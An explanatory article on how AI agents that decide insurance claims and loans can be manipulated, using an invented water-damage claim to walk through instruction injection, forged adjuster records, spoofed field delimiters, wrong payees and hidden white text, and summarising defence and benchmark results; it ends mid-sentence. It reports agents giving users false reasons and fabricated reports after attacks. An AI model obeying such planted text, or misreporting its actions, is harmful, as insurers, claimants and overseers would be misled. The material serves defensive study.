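# Security risks of AI agents that decide insurance claims and other regulated cases

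## How an AI agent handles an insurance claim

An insurance claim is a request for payment after a loss that an insurance policy may cover. Adjudication is the job of deciding whether the policy covers the loss and how much the insurer owes. People have traditionally done this by reading forms, invoices, photographs and reports, but insurers have begun to give parts of the work to AI agents. These are language models that work through a task in steps and act by calling software tools, some of which can change a claim's status or send money. People outside the insurer write much of what an agent reads, and many of them gain or lose by the result. This creates a security problem because anyone who wants a particular decision can write a document meant to steer the model towards it. Banks that use agents to read loan applications have the same problem.

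### From the loss to the payment

A claim on a home policy starts when the policyholder tells the insurer about the damage. The insurer may then send a "proof of loss" form, which the California Department of Insurance's *Residential Property Claims Guide* (2023) describes as a formal statement that helps the insurer work out what it owes. The policyholder adds receipts and photographs. An adjuster, who is trained to assess damage, may visit the house, but insurers in Washington State have no duty to send one, according to the state Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Consider the value of a claim*. When nobody visits, the decision is based on the claim file, which is everything the insurer holds on that claim: the policy, forms, letters, reports, invoices, photographs and notes.

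*InsClaimBench* (2026), a test set for language models from Fudan and Nanjing universities, breaks adjudication into three judgments:

- **Eligibility.** Was the policy in force, did the loss fall within its period, and does any failure by the customer to disclose facts bar the claim?
- **Event and cause.** What happened, and what brought it about?
- **Coverage and exclusions.** Does the policy extend to this kind of loss, and does an exclusion (a clause that takes certain losses out of the cover) apply?

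The claim is payable only if all three judgments go in its favour. An exclusion blocks payment only if the fact it describes is present, that fact has the required connection with the loss, the clause is legally effective, and no exception restores the cover. One false finding can therefore defeat a valid claim, whereas an invalid claim is paid only if every judgment that rightly went against it is overturned, though there may be only one.

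The amount is then a calculation. In the benchmark's worked example, a medical bill comes to 24,000 yuan. Of this, 2,000 falls outside the covered expenses and other compensation accounts for 10,000, which leaves x = 12,000. The policy reimburses half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest:

G(x) = 0.5 × min(x, 10,000) + max(x − 10,000, 0) = 5,000 + 2,000 = 7,000 yuan

The insurer owes this sum or the amount left under the policy limit, whichever is smaller. If only 6,500 is left, it owes 6,500. If it owes 7,000 and has already advanced 1,000, it now transfers 6,000. The reimbursement rates and the limit come from the policy, but the size of the bill and the reason for the treatment come from documents that someone sent in.

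Home claims follow the same order, but the payment is calculated differently. The adjuster applies the deductible (the part of the loss that the policyholder bears) and any coverage limits, then shares the estimate. Insurers usually pay in several instalments, according to *What You Should Know About Settling a Homeowners Insurance Claim* (2022) from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators work together. Policyholders who disagree with the outcome can take it up with the claims manager, complain to the state regulator or hire a lawyer. In Washington, those who dispute the amount also have a right to an appraisal.

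### What the model does and what the software does

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues the text it is given. It receives the insurer's instructions, the claimant's letter and the results of database queries as one sequence of text, so it can follow words in the letter as if they were instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

By itself the model can only produce output such as text. It needs a tool call to do anything else: a structured request, giving the name of an operation and the values to use, which makes other software do something. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers from the company that makes the Claude models, sets out the usual loop:

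1. The insurer's software sends the model the task and a list of available tools.
2. The model replies with a request, for instance to look up a policy by its number.
3. The software runs the lookup and adds the result to the text.
4. The software sends the whole text back, and the model either makes another request or gives its final answer.

When an agent "pays" a claim, it sends a request to the insurer's payment software, which moves the money or refuses the request. But the request may contain little more than a claim number, a payee and an amount. A request based on a false invoice then looks the same as one based on an honest invoice.

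The systems that insurers call agents differ in how much freedom they have. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of steps in code, from agents, in which the model chooses its own steps and tools. It recommends agents for problems whose steps nobody can set in advance. It also describes their autonomy as "ideal for scaling tasks in trusted environments", a condition that a claims inbox hardly meets.

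*For People. For Pets. For Trust*, from the German insurance group Allianz, describes a fixed pipeline. Customers upload documents such as invoices. Software extracts the text, AI models check fields such as the invoice date and policy number, and the system compares them with the policy data. Uncertain cases go to a person. In German pet insurance, fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in 2025. Insurers call this straight-through processing, meaning that the system decides and pays a claim without a person looking at it first. A forged invoice can still fool this kind of pipeline, but stray text is less likely to get through because software can reject anything in a date field that is not a date.

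An AI agent can also recommend a decision and leave a person to make it. Allianz's Project Nemo, launched in Australia in July 2025, handles claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* lists seven agents. One plans the work, one watches over data security, and four check the cover, compare the claim with weather records, look for fraud and work out the payout. The last writes a summary for a member of staff, who makes the payment decision. In Anthropic's terms, this sequence looks closer to a workflow than to an agent. Allianz states there that "payout decisions are never automated". Its later account of food-spoilage claims mentions only that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. Both descriptions may be accurate, but if a company sent only the rejections to people, nobody would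 check the software's approvals for mistakes.

In the third arrangement, the agent pays the claim. US regulators are drafting terms for these differences. A questionnaire for insurers in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), a set of meeting papers, uses "support" for a system that supplies information without suggesting a decision, "augmentation" for one that suggests an answer to a person, and "automation" for one that runs without human intervention. A support system can easily become an augmentation system. Guidewire's *Securing a Claim Summarization Agent*, guidance from a firm that sells software to insurers, covers an agent whose name suggests support, but it counts as augmentation because its output includes a recommended action and an estimate of the insurer's exposure in dollars.

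Edin Imsirovic of the insurance rating agency AM Best told the same NAIC group in August 2026 that agents in insurance are still mostly in early pilots. Imsirovic said agents that route and pay claims are among the uses that need the strictest governance. But the tools for building such agents are spreading quickly across the economy. Imsirovic cited a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England that found the number of tool servers able to execute payments grew from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

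### An invented claim for water damage

The following case and its figures are invented. A water supply line bursts under a household's kitchen sink and soaks the cabinet and the floor. The repairer lifts the floor and also finds rot from a pipe that has been leaking slowly for months. The invoice comes to $5,800, of which $2,200 is for the damage from the burst and $3,600 is for the rot. The policy has a $1,000 deductible, so the household claims $4,800.

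The household can recover only $1,200, which is the $2,200 of covered damage less the $1,000 deductible. Home policies often cover sudden, accidental water damage, but most exclude gradual leaks, even if the owner could not have known about them, according to the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *leaks water damage and mold*. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Unexpected indoor waterfall?* (2026) gives the same general rule. Payment of the remaining $3,600 depends on a single finding, the cause of the rot.

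The insurer has given the claim to an agent with six tools. Three are for gathering and working out information, and let the agent read the documents, look up the policy and estimate the loss. The other three let it act by setting the claim's status, issuing payment and writing to the claimant. An approval gate is a point at which software stops the agent until an authorised person approves an action. The only one here applies to payments of $5,000 or more.

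If all goes well, the agent notices the two causes of damage, approves part of the claim, pays $1,200 and writes to explain why the policy does not cover the rot. If the agent wrongly accepts that the burst caused all the damage, it pays $4,800. Either payment falls below the threshold, so no one at the insurer sees it before the agent pays it.

Guidewire recommends a stricter rule in its sample design, where a person must approve every settlement, whatever its size, and any other action on a claim whose estimated exposure exceeds a set amount. Both the $1,200 and the $4,800 payments would then wait for a person, and the insurer could no longer pay any claim automatically. A threshold keeps smaller payments fast, but its protection depends on which number the software checks. In Guidewire's design, the model estimates the exposure itself after reading the documents. The invented insurer checks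 the amount in the payment request, which is more reliable, but home claims normally involve several payments, so an agent could send three of $4,000 on one claim without needing approval. A limit on the total paid per claim would prevent this.

### Who writes the file, and who gains from an error

Guidewire calls claim-summarisation agents the riskiest kind on its platform because they have to read material from third parties. A claim file mixes this material with data from the system of record, the insurer's own database, which claimants cannot write to. In the water-damage claim, the outside material comes from the household and the repairer. Injury and liability claims also include material from doctors and opposing lawyers.

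| Input | Who writes it | What the writer may want |
|---|---|---|
| Claim form, photographs, letters | Claimant | Payment for a loss outside the policy, or a larger sum |
| Invoice, report on the cause of damage | Repairer | Payment for more work |
| Medical report | Doctor or clinic | Payment for treatment, or a result that helps the patient |
| Demand letter | Opposing lawyer | A larger settlement for the client |
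| Adjuster's note | Insurer's staff or an independent adjuster | Usually nothing, but the note may repeat what others told the adjuster |
| Policy terms, deductible, limits, past payments | Insurer, in the system of record | Outsiders cannot write here |

Guidewire sensibly lists adjusters' notes among the outside sources, because an adjuster who writes down the repairer's account of the rot puts the repairer's words into a document that looks like the insurer's own. An agent's tools can also obscure where a statement came from. The tool that reads documents belongs to the insurer, but outsiders wrote the text it returns, and a loss estimate is only as reliable as the invoice it is based on. The agent can also carry an error into the system of record. If a misleading letter leads it to set the status to "approved", the next program to query the database finds the approval but no record that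 it was based on a claimant's words.

In this case, the household gains $3,600 from a wrongful approval. The repairer may also gain, by being paid to replace the rotten floor. The repairer's stake grows if the household signs an "assignment of benefits". The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner warns that this form may let a contractor negotiate and settle the claim with the insurer without the householder's approval. The repairer, who wrote the main piece of evidence, could then also settle the claim.

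An opposing party may want the claim denied. Suppose a plumber fitted the supply line badly. An insurer that pays for the damage can often try to recover the money from whoever caused it, so the plumber would prefer a denial, and a letter blaming the household for neglect might help to get one. An agent trained or instructed only to be suspicious of claimants would be poorly prepared for that letter. In a liability claim, where someone the policyholder has injured seeks money from the policyholder's insurer, the injured person's lawyer wants a larger settlement. The insurer also has an interest in the outcome, since each wrongful denial saves it money in the short run.

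### Why the decision is regulated

That interest is one reason why an insurer is not free to decide claims as it likes. In Washington, a policyholder is entitled to a clear explanation of what the policy covers, a prompt response, and a timely decision and payment. California's fair claims regulations set deadlines for acknowledging, evaluating, deciding and paying claims. The insurer still has these duties when software does the work. NAIC's draft questionnaire asks companies how they review high-risk models for compliance with laws on unfair claims settlement. Imsirovic's list of evidence for agents includes logs that let a company reconstruct what the system did.

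For the invented claim, the insurer therefore needs to be able to explain and defend paying $1,200, keep a record of the documents and tool calls that led to the figure, and give the household a way to contest it. The household probably wouldn't complain if it were wrongly paid $4,800, but it would have good reason to object if the agent wrongly denied the whole claim. The insurer is thus more likely to hear about wrongful denials than wrongful approvals.

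The same pattern occurs wherever an organisation bases a decision on documents from someone with a stake in the outcome. A loan applicant sends payslips and bank statements to a lender. An employee sends receipts with an expense claim. In prior authorisation, a clinic sends medical notes to a health insurer, which decides before the treatment whether to cover it. NAIC's draft lists prior authorisation, alongside claims, among the uses of AI that regulators may ask about. In each case the decision-maker holds some trusted records, such as a repayment history, a travel policy or a list of covered treatments, and has to combine them with the submitted documents.

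## Ways a submitted document can change the decision

To decide the water-damage claim, the agent has to compare the policy record with the household's papers, so the insurer's software gives the model both. In those papers, someone who wants the full $4,800 can write instructions to the model, imitate one of the insurer's own records, or lie about the leak, as in ordinary insurance fraud. Any of these can also lead to a wrong claim number, payee or amount in the payment request.

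### Why the model has no firm boundary

Language models do not keep commands and data apart, as ordinary software can. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types a database command into a form field, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the contents of the field to the database separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. With language models, David C writes for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, developers mix their own instructions with untrusted text and then rely on a boundary that current models "simply do not enforce". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, developers may never fully remove the weakness, and the NCSC advises concentrating on limiting the damage.

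*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first account of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker leaves text where the model will later read it, without ever talking to the model. The paper showed that instructions hidden from visitors on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing chatbot when it read the page. An attacker can plant such text more easily in a claim file, because the insurer asks for the documents and has to read them.

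Developers put role tags around each passage to mark whether it comes from the operator, the user or a tool, and they train models to give tool output no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how these tags affect a model internally. They wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. When they tagged text written in the style of a user as tool output, the classifier still gave a 76–88% probability that it was a user's, across four models of modest size. Text that included a statement that it came from the user had a similar effect. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier gave the command the lowest probability of being a user's, and 70% of the time when it gave the highest.

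### An order to approve

Suppose the repairer adds a line to the invoice instructing any software that reads it to approve the full amount. If the model follows the instruction, the agent sets the status to "approved" and pays $4,800, which is below the $5,000 gate. In an injected approval like this one, the agent approves a claim because a submitted document contained an order to do so or a false statement that someone had already authorised it.

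An adjuster who saw that line would probably question the repairer, but the repairer can hide it. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025), a study of language models that review scientific papers, put its instructions to the model in white, one-point type in the corner of the last page. A human reader would see a blank corner, but the software that converts the PDF into text passed the instructions to the model.

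Recent models resist crude orders well. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), only 0.2% of 935 ready-made instruction attacks succeeded against an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. This result is less reassuring for the order in the invoice, because such test attacks mostly try to make the agent do something unrelated to its task, such as forwarding confidential mail, while the invoice order is for something the agent might have done anyway. Every model in *Hidden in Memory* (2026) acted on a planted goal far more often when the goal was close to the user's own request.

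### A false record

The household could leave out the order and instead add a page laid out like an addendum to the file, reporting that the insurer's adjuster inspected the kitchen and attributed all the damage to the burst. If the model takes this for the adjuster's finding, applying the policy correctly now gives $5,800 − $1,000 = $4,800. This is data injection, in which text contains no order but is made to look like trusted data.

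*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. A filter that looks for instructions would find little in this email, because the danger depends on whether the approval actually happened. A similar trick worked in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), in a test where a model decides whether to accept a scientific paper. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a forged update to a reviewer's score that the attacker had placed in the authors' rebuttal. *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) applies the trick to retail and insurance claims, using customers' notes that claim a supervisor has already approved the request.

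Choi and colleagues, most of them at Seoul National University, put the difference between the two kinds of injection into symbols. The model receives an instruction, I, and agent data, which have two parts. Trusted data, Dₜ, are what the tools or the agent generate by their own logic, such as the name of an email's sender or the record of which tools the agent has called. Untrusted data, Dᵤ, are what outsiders can control, such as the body of the email. The attacker places some text, Dₐ, inside the untrusted part, which gives Dᵤ ‖ Dₐ. In instruction injection, the model responds almost as if that text had been part of its instructions:

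LLM(I, (Dₜ, Dᵤ ‖ Dₐ)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ Dₐ, (Dₜ, Dᵤ))

In data injection, it responds almost as if the text had been part of the trusted data:

LLM(I, (Dₜ, Dᵤ ‖ Dₐ)) ≈ LLM(I, (Dₜ ‖ Dₐ, Dᵤ))

The left-hand sides of the two equations have the same form because in both cases the attacker writes only in a field open to outsiders. In the water claim, I is the insurer's instruction to decide the claim under the policy, Dₜ includes the deductible and the label showing who sent each document, and Dᵤ is the wording of the household's papers. A defence could keep all outside text out of I and still give no protection against the attack described by the second equation.

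The technique in the paper exploits the quotation marks, brackets or line breaks that usually separate fields in the tool results a model receives. The attacker writes similar marks inside an open field, followed by what looks like a new record with a false author. Conventional software ignores such marks unless they match the format exactly, but a language model infers the structure from what seems likely, so roughly similar marks can be enough. On GPT-5.2, fake records with dollar signs in place of quotation marks succeeded in 38.8% of attempts, compared with 41.8% for the standard version.

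Choi and colleagues first tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on their own, without an agent, by asking simple questions about a tool result, such as who wrote the first comment. Under attack, the models gave the attacker's answer in 31.3–43.3% of cases when the data were in JSON, a common format for exchanging records, and in 33.3–100% when the data described a web page. In the second experiment, an agent built on GPT-5.2 attempted 96 office, chat, banking and travel tasks. Of 108 data injections, 49.1% succeeded, compared with 0.2% of instruction attacks. None of the tasks was an insurance claim, and only nine of the injections were in the banking set.

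They also attacked products that people already use. In one attack, a user asks a coding agent to review a proposed change to a program and merge it if it looks good. The attacker's description of the change includes a fake record of the agent fetching the code, along with a harmless version of that code. The agent reviews the harmless version, never fetches the real one and merges the malicious change. This worked on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. It is the closest of their attacks to a claims decision, since the user asked for a review and a possible approval. The equivalent in the water claim would be a fake record of a finished loss estimate that attributed the whole $5,800 to the burst, which might lead the agent to skip its own estimate.

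An attacker who forges records this way needs to know how the agent formats its data. Choi and colleagues recovered the formats by reading open-source code, watching the agents' output, taking apart the software or getting models to reveal them. A household would have few ways to learn the formats of an insurer's internal system. It could write the plain addendum without knowing them, but the model would be less likely to mistake that for the insurer's record.

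### Forged evidence

Now suppose the repairer falsely writes on an ordinary invoice that the burst caused the rot. The model correctly treats this as the repairer's statement, and an adjuster who relied on the same invoice would also pay $4,800. This is ordinary insurance fraud, and solving prompt injection completely would not prevent it. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao et al., 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, likewise lists prompt injection separately from deepfakes that defeat identity checks.

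The term "data injection" can cause confusion here. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) uses it for concealed skill lists and invented experience in job applications. A hiring system treats these as the applicant's own words, so an invented job is closer to the false invoice than to the fake adjuster's note.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, defines injection as text meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. A false statement about something the source does have authority over is misinformation, and detecting it ordinarily takes independent evidence. In the study's example, an online marketplace has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence puts the refund at $1,074.99. The buyer's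 figure is injection because the agent's task specifies that the order record determines the amount. If the task were only to note the buyer's reason for wanting a refund, a false story about the damage would be misinformation rather than injection.

In the water claim, the repairer is a proper source on what was under the floor, but not on what the policy covers. Neither the repairer nor the household can establish that an adjuster inspected the kitchen. The household's addendum is therefore an injection and the false invoice is not, although both cost the insurer $3,600. They also require different checks, because the insurer can look up an alleged inspection in its own records but may have to send someone to look at the floor to find out what caused the rot.

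Deciding who has authority over each question also suits a claim file better than simply splitting its data into trusted and untrusted. An adjuster's note can include the repairer's words, and the insurer can hardly settle the claim without an outsider's invoice.

Some statements are still hard to classify. The household might write that an adjuster promised on the phone to cover the whole floor, which adjusters do sometimes say. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that if the agent cannot verify such a statement, it can reduce wrongful payments only by increasing wrongful refusals, and vice versa. Either the call took place and the insurer should honour the promise, or the household invented it. If the agent has the same information in both cases, it must approve with the same probability, p. It then pays the dishonest household with probability p and refuses the honest one with probability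 1 − p. They acknowledge that this does not show that such indistinguishable cases always exist. Here, an insurer that recorded its adjusters' calls could check whether the promise was made.

### The wrong claim, payee or amount

An attacker can try to corrupt any value in the agent's payment request. *Tool Chain Manipulation and Injection*, a risk description from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists false account numbers, amounts and authorisation codes among the dangers. Its scenarios include payments to an attacker's account and artificially low risk scores that lead a lender to approve a bad loan. It does not measure how often such attacks work.

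In the water claim, the repairer could add false bank details formatted to look like an entry from the policy record. The agent might then decide the claim and calculate the $1,200 correctly but send the money to the wrong account. A wrong claim number could charge the payment to a neighbour's policy. It could also bypass a limit on the total paid per claim, because the software would count the payment towards a different claim.

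Choi and colleagues demonstrated this kind of mix-up in online shopping. They posted a product review containing a fake "Read More" button with the same identifier as the page's real "Buy Now" button. An agent asked to summarise the reviews tried to click "Read More" and bought the product instead. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and an open-source agent called Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives buttons random identifiers that an attacker can't predict. Claim numbers offer less protection because claimants usually know their own.

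An insurer can catch a wrong payee or claim number fairly easily if its database already holds the correct one. The amount is harder to check. Software can confirm that $4,800 is within the policy limit and equals the invoice less the deductible, but the correct payment of $1,200 depends on what caused the rot, which isn't in the database.

### Why an injected approval looks like normal work

Much of the research on prompt injection assumes that the attacker wants something unrelated to the user's task. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) includes this in its definition, which says that the injected text specifies an attack task different from the user's. But the household only wants the agent to approve a claim. Approval is a normal outcome of the agent's job, and the agent would be approving the claim it is already handling,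 with the tool the insurer provided. The right and wrong payment requests differ in one number. If the slow leak had caused the whole loss, the agent should have denied the claim, and a wrongful approval would look the same as approving an honest claim for the same amount.

Permissions do not separate a legitimate payment from one caused by instructions in a submitted document. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes such indirect injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider gets a program to use powers that the outsider lacks. A household making a claim cannot issue a payment from the insurer's account, but the insurer has authorised the agent to do so.

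Defences that look for unrelated or unauthorised tool calls therefore seem likely to miss an injected approval. *AgentTracer* (2026), for example, uses the user's request to determine which operations the task needs, then checks the agent's tool calls against them. This should stop a document from adding a step to the task. But approving or denying the claim is already one of the steps, so a wrongful approval could well pass.

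Choi and colleagues tested several defences against the same 108 data injections:

| Defence added to the GPT-5.2 agent | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, which screens incoming text for injected orders | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck, which compares actions with the user's task | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT, which plans the steps before it carries them out | 40.7% |
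| Progent, which restricts tools and the values sent to them | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode, which tracks where each value came from | 0% |

AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a person. It identified the false data as the problem in only one of those 14, so the reviewer would usually have started from the wrong explanation. CaMeL stopped every attack, but with it the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%.

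Zhang and colleagues built 90 cases around decisions that the agent already had to make, in an office, a software project and a marketplace. They followed 173 corrupted tool calls through two defences, one of them Progent. The defences blocked 11, all through checks on the values in the call and none through checks on which tool the agent had chosen. Progent had roughly halved the attacks' success rate in the other experiment, but here it only lowered it from 17.0% to 15.4%. The agent often had to find the right values in documents during the task, so Progent had little to check them against. Much the same applies to a claims agent that takes the cause of damage from an invoice.

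The argument therefore holds for checks on the choice of tool or its fit with the task, where two separate groups have now found the weakness, but it doesn't hold for all defences. An insurer that compares the payee with its own records, or looks up the alleged inspection, can catch the error however the attacker produced it. An attack that gets past a defence can also still fail. Even with no defence, the models in Zhang and colleagues' study resisted or ignored most attempts. Removing suspicious text before the model read it cut the success rate to 6.6%, but this worked least well against text that misstated the facts or misinterpreted the records, as the household's addendum does. Neither group tested insurance claims or the newest models.

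### Denials, disclosures and false reasons

The plumber who fitted the supply line badly wants the insurer to refuse the claim. Zhang and colleagues include a comparable dispute over a used camera. The buyer measured 8.2 frames per second from a camera advertised at 20, and the seller stands to lose $2,799.99. The seller's evidence contains text meant to make the agent treat those measurements as subjective impressions and refuse the refund. A refusal is as ordinary as an approval, so a check on the agent's task is no more likely to stop a manipulated refusal than a manipulated approval.

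Greshake and colleagues listed data theft among the dangers in 2023. A claim file can hold medical reports and bank details, and an agent that writes letters can send them to the wrong person. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models by asking them to prepare a product offer while an untrusted memo claimed that the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation were required. In 40 of the 90 sessions where a privacy rule restricted the use of these details, the model put protected information into a tool call. The customers were fictional and no data left the test system. In an injury claim, an opposing lawyer could try the same thing by writing that the insurer's reply must include the claimant's full medical history.

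An attack can also put false information into the agent's own writing. In 38 of the 90 cases from Zhang and colleagues, the harm was in text that the agent wrote, such as a fabricated investigation report. An agent misled by the household's addendum might record that an adjuster had confirmed a sudden burst, and later readers of the insurer's database would find that false reason beside the approval.

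False reasons can also mislead the person who approves an agent's actions. In one of the attacks by Choi and colleagues, Claude Code asked the user for permission to install a malicious package and described it as "suggested by maintainer", a lie the attacker had planted. A manager at the insurer who was asked to approve $4,800 "following the adjuster's inspection" would also be relying on a false reason.

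## Tests of claim and loan decisions with no attacker

An agent can also mistakenly pay the full $4,800 on the water-damage claim when everyone has written honestly. The repairer's invoice might list the burst and the slow leak separately, and the model could still attribute the rot to the burst. Researchers need to measure how often such errors occur without an attack before they can tell how many more an attack causes. If an agent wrongly approves 20% of invalid claims without a planted document and 25% with one, the document accounts for about five percentage points.

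### Whole claims in InsClaimBench

*InsClaimBench*, published in October 2026, covers the whole decision, from reading the claim file to setting the amount. Claims experts and language models drew up rules from policy terms, insurance law and professional knowledge. Each rule is a statement that is true or false of a given claim, such as "the loss fell within the insurance period". GPT-5.6-Sol, a model from OpenAI, wrote claim files to match chosen true-or-false answers for these rules. Formulas set by experts turned those answers into three judgments, on eligibility, cause and coverage, and then into a decision and an amount.

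This produced 3,780 cases in motor, property and health insurance, with 86,656 rule judgments in total. The cases form 375 families, each with a base case and about nine variants. Each variant changes the facts behind one rule and leaves unrelated facts unchanged.

The researchers gave six models the complete files and used separate requests to ask for each rule, each of the three judgments, the decision and the amount.

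| Model | Decision right | Decision and amount right | Single rules right | Every rule in the case right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.05% | 69.72% | 95.48% | 36.90% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 79.29% | 73.15% | 94.58% | 31.96% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 77.46% | 69.21% | 87.13% | 26.51% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 76.64% | 64.88% | 91.85% | 26.43% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.19% | 64.26% | 89.31% | 14.68% |
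| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.23% | 47.54% | 91.48% | 15.03% |

Four claims experts judged a sample of about 10% of the families without seeing the reference answers. They got 96.79% of decisions right, compared with about 80% for the best model. The comparison is rough because the models were scored on all the cases. The experts also disagreed with each other on nearly 9% of judgments, so some of the reference answers are probably debatable.

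The second column matters most for the water-damage claim. The household is owed $1,200, so an agent that pays $4,800 is right to pay but pays the wrong amount. A test that scored only the decision would count this overpayment as a success. Kimi-K2.6 made the most correct decisions of the six models but ranked fifth when the amount also had to be right.

Of the three judgments, all six models did worst on the event and its cause, scoring between 70.21% and 75.58%, while the experts did best on it, at 97.61%. This judgment also determines who pays for the rot. However, mistakes about the cause led to wrong decisions less often than other mistakes. When GPT-5.6-Sol got the cause wrong, its decision was also wrong in 42.25% of cases, compared with 62.63% when it got eligibility wrong.

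Wrongful approvals and wrongful denials count equally in these accuracy figures. An 80% score therefore doesn't measure how many invalid claims a model would pay, which is the number an attacker wants to raise.

### From single rules to whole claims

A model can get 95% of rules right and still make a mistake in most files, because each file involves so many rules. There are 86,656 ÷ 3,780 ≈ 23 per case. If mistakes fell at random, GPT-5.6-Sol would get every rule right in this share of cases:

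0.955²³ ≈ 0.35

The observed figure was close, at 36.90%. The same calculation predicts about 4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but the model got every rule right in 26.51% of cases, so its mistakes must be concentrated in some of the cases.

The experts' mistakes were far more concentrated than GPT-5.6-Sol's. The experts were right on 93.99% of rules, a little below GPT-5.6-Sol, but they got every rule right in 92.46% of cases. They must therefore have got roughly four in five rules wrong in the remaining cases, which looks more like misreading a whole claim than overlooking a clause. GPT-5.6-Sol typically made one or two mistakes in a flawed case. A colleague checking the work would probably find the experts' mistakes more easily.

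The number of rules does not fully explain how well the models decided claims. All six did worst on medical claims, which averaged 17 rules, compared with 28 for property claims. The request for a decision did not include the model's answers about the rules, so a wrong answer about a rule could not itself cause a wrong payment.

### Right payments for wrong reasons

GPT-5.6-Sol got at least one rule wrong in about three-fifths of the cases it decided correctly. For Kimi-K2.6, the share was over four-fifths. A single finding against a claim is enough to defeat it, so a model can correctly refuse an invalid claim for the wrong reason. Two mistakes can also cancel out. In the benchmark's worked example, an illness policy has a waiting period with an exception for accidents, so a model that overlooked both clauses would still correctly pay an accident claim.

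In some of the paired cases, the changed fact should reverse one of the three judgments without changing the payment. Models still got that judgment wrong in 27.41–68.03% of the pairs where they got both payments right, though each model had only 111 to 147 such pairs.

Conversely, models got the second amount wrong in 8.69–18.89% of the pairs where they had judged all the changed rules correctly in both versions and got the first amount right. Similarly, an insurer's agent might accept a repairer's corrected invoice and then pay the wrong sum.

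Wrong reasons matter even when the payment is right, since the household is entitled to an accurate explanation. The same problem arises in lending. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) compared the reasons that four small open models gave for denying real US mortgage applications with the reasons the lenders had recorded. The overlap, measured as the number of shared reasons divided by the number that either side gave, averaged between 0.21 and 0.40. The researchers also edited applications from minority neighbourhoods so that they appeared to come from White ones. Three of the models matched the lender slightly less well on the original version, mostly because they added reasons that the lender had not cited. Much stronger models may do better, since these have only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

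### Why other benchmarks give different figures

*InsClaimBench* scores may overstate or understate how well a working claims agent would perform. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the cases and was also one of the six models tested, which could have given it an advantage. To check for this, the researchers had a DeepSeek model write a second set, and no model's decision accuracy on any type of insurance changed by more than 1.09 percentage points. But both sets are tidier than real files, which often contain gaps and contradictions. The models also worked from text alone, with no photographs and no tools for looking up the policy. Three of the six are "Flash" versions, designed for speed and low cost, and the test did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

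Older models have scored higher on a related task, underwriting, which means deciding whether to insure an applicant and on what terms. In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026), Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues at Snorkel AI, which sells data and evaluation services, tested 13 models on 300 underwriting tasks. Their agents could search a database and question a simulated underwriter. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 90.3% of answers right according to the paper's results table, or 88.3% according to its text. The weakest models got 30%.

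The scores were probably high partly because the agents could solve the tasks by finding the right table and applying a fictional company's guidelines. They did not have to work out the cause of a loss from conflicting evidence. The scores also fell by up to 20% when a model had to succeed every time it repeated a task. That drop would matter to an insurer, which has to treat similar claims alike.

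Reading financial records was about as hard for models as deciding claims. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on questions from real users of a mortgage assistant, using invented bank statements and loan applications. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8% on F1, which penalises both missed items and items wrongly included. When asked to list transactions, it tended to include too many. Having it rate its confidence in each one, and keeping only the surest, raised its score to 83.6%.

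### The same model in different software

An agent's harness is the software that carries out its tool calls and controls what the model reads and whether anything checks its actions. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) measured how much the harness affects compliance with a bank's rules when the model stays the same.

The test used a simulated retail bank with 13 tools for taking actions, such as refunding a fee, and six for looking things up. Most of the working rules in the bank's manual paraphrase EU law on matters such as consumer credit, payments and money laundering. The bank carried out every action the agent requested, even forbidden ones. Four open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers, each handled 156 cases in each of five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 conversations. A program scored the conversations from the log of actions and messages, and counted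 a case as correct only if the agent did everything required and nothing forbidden.

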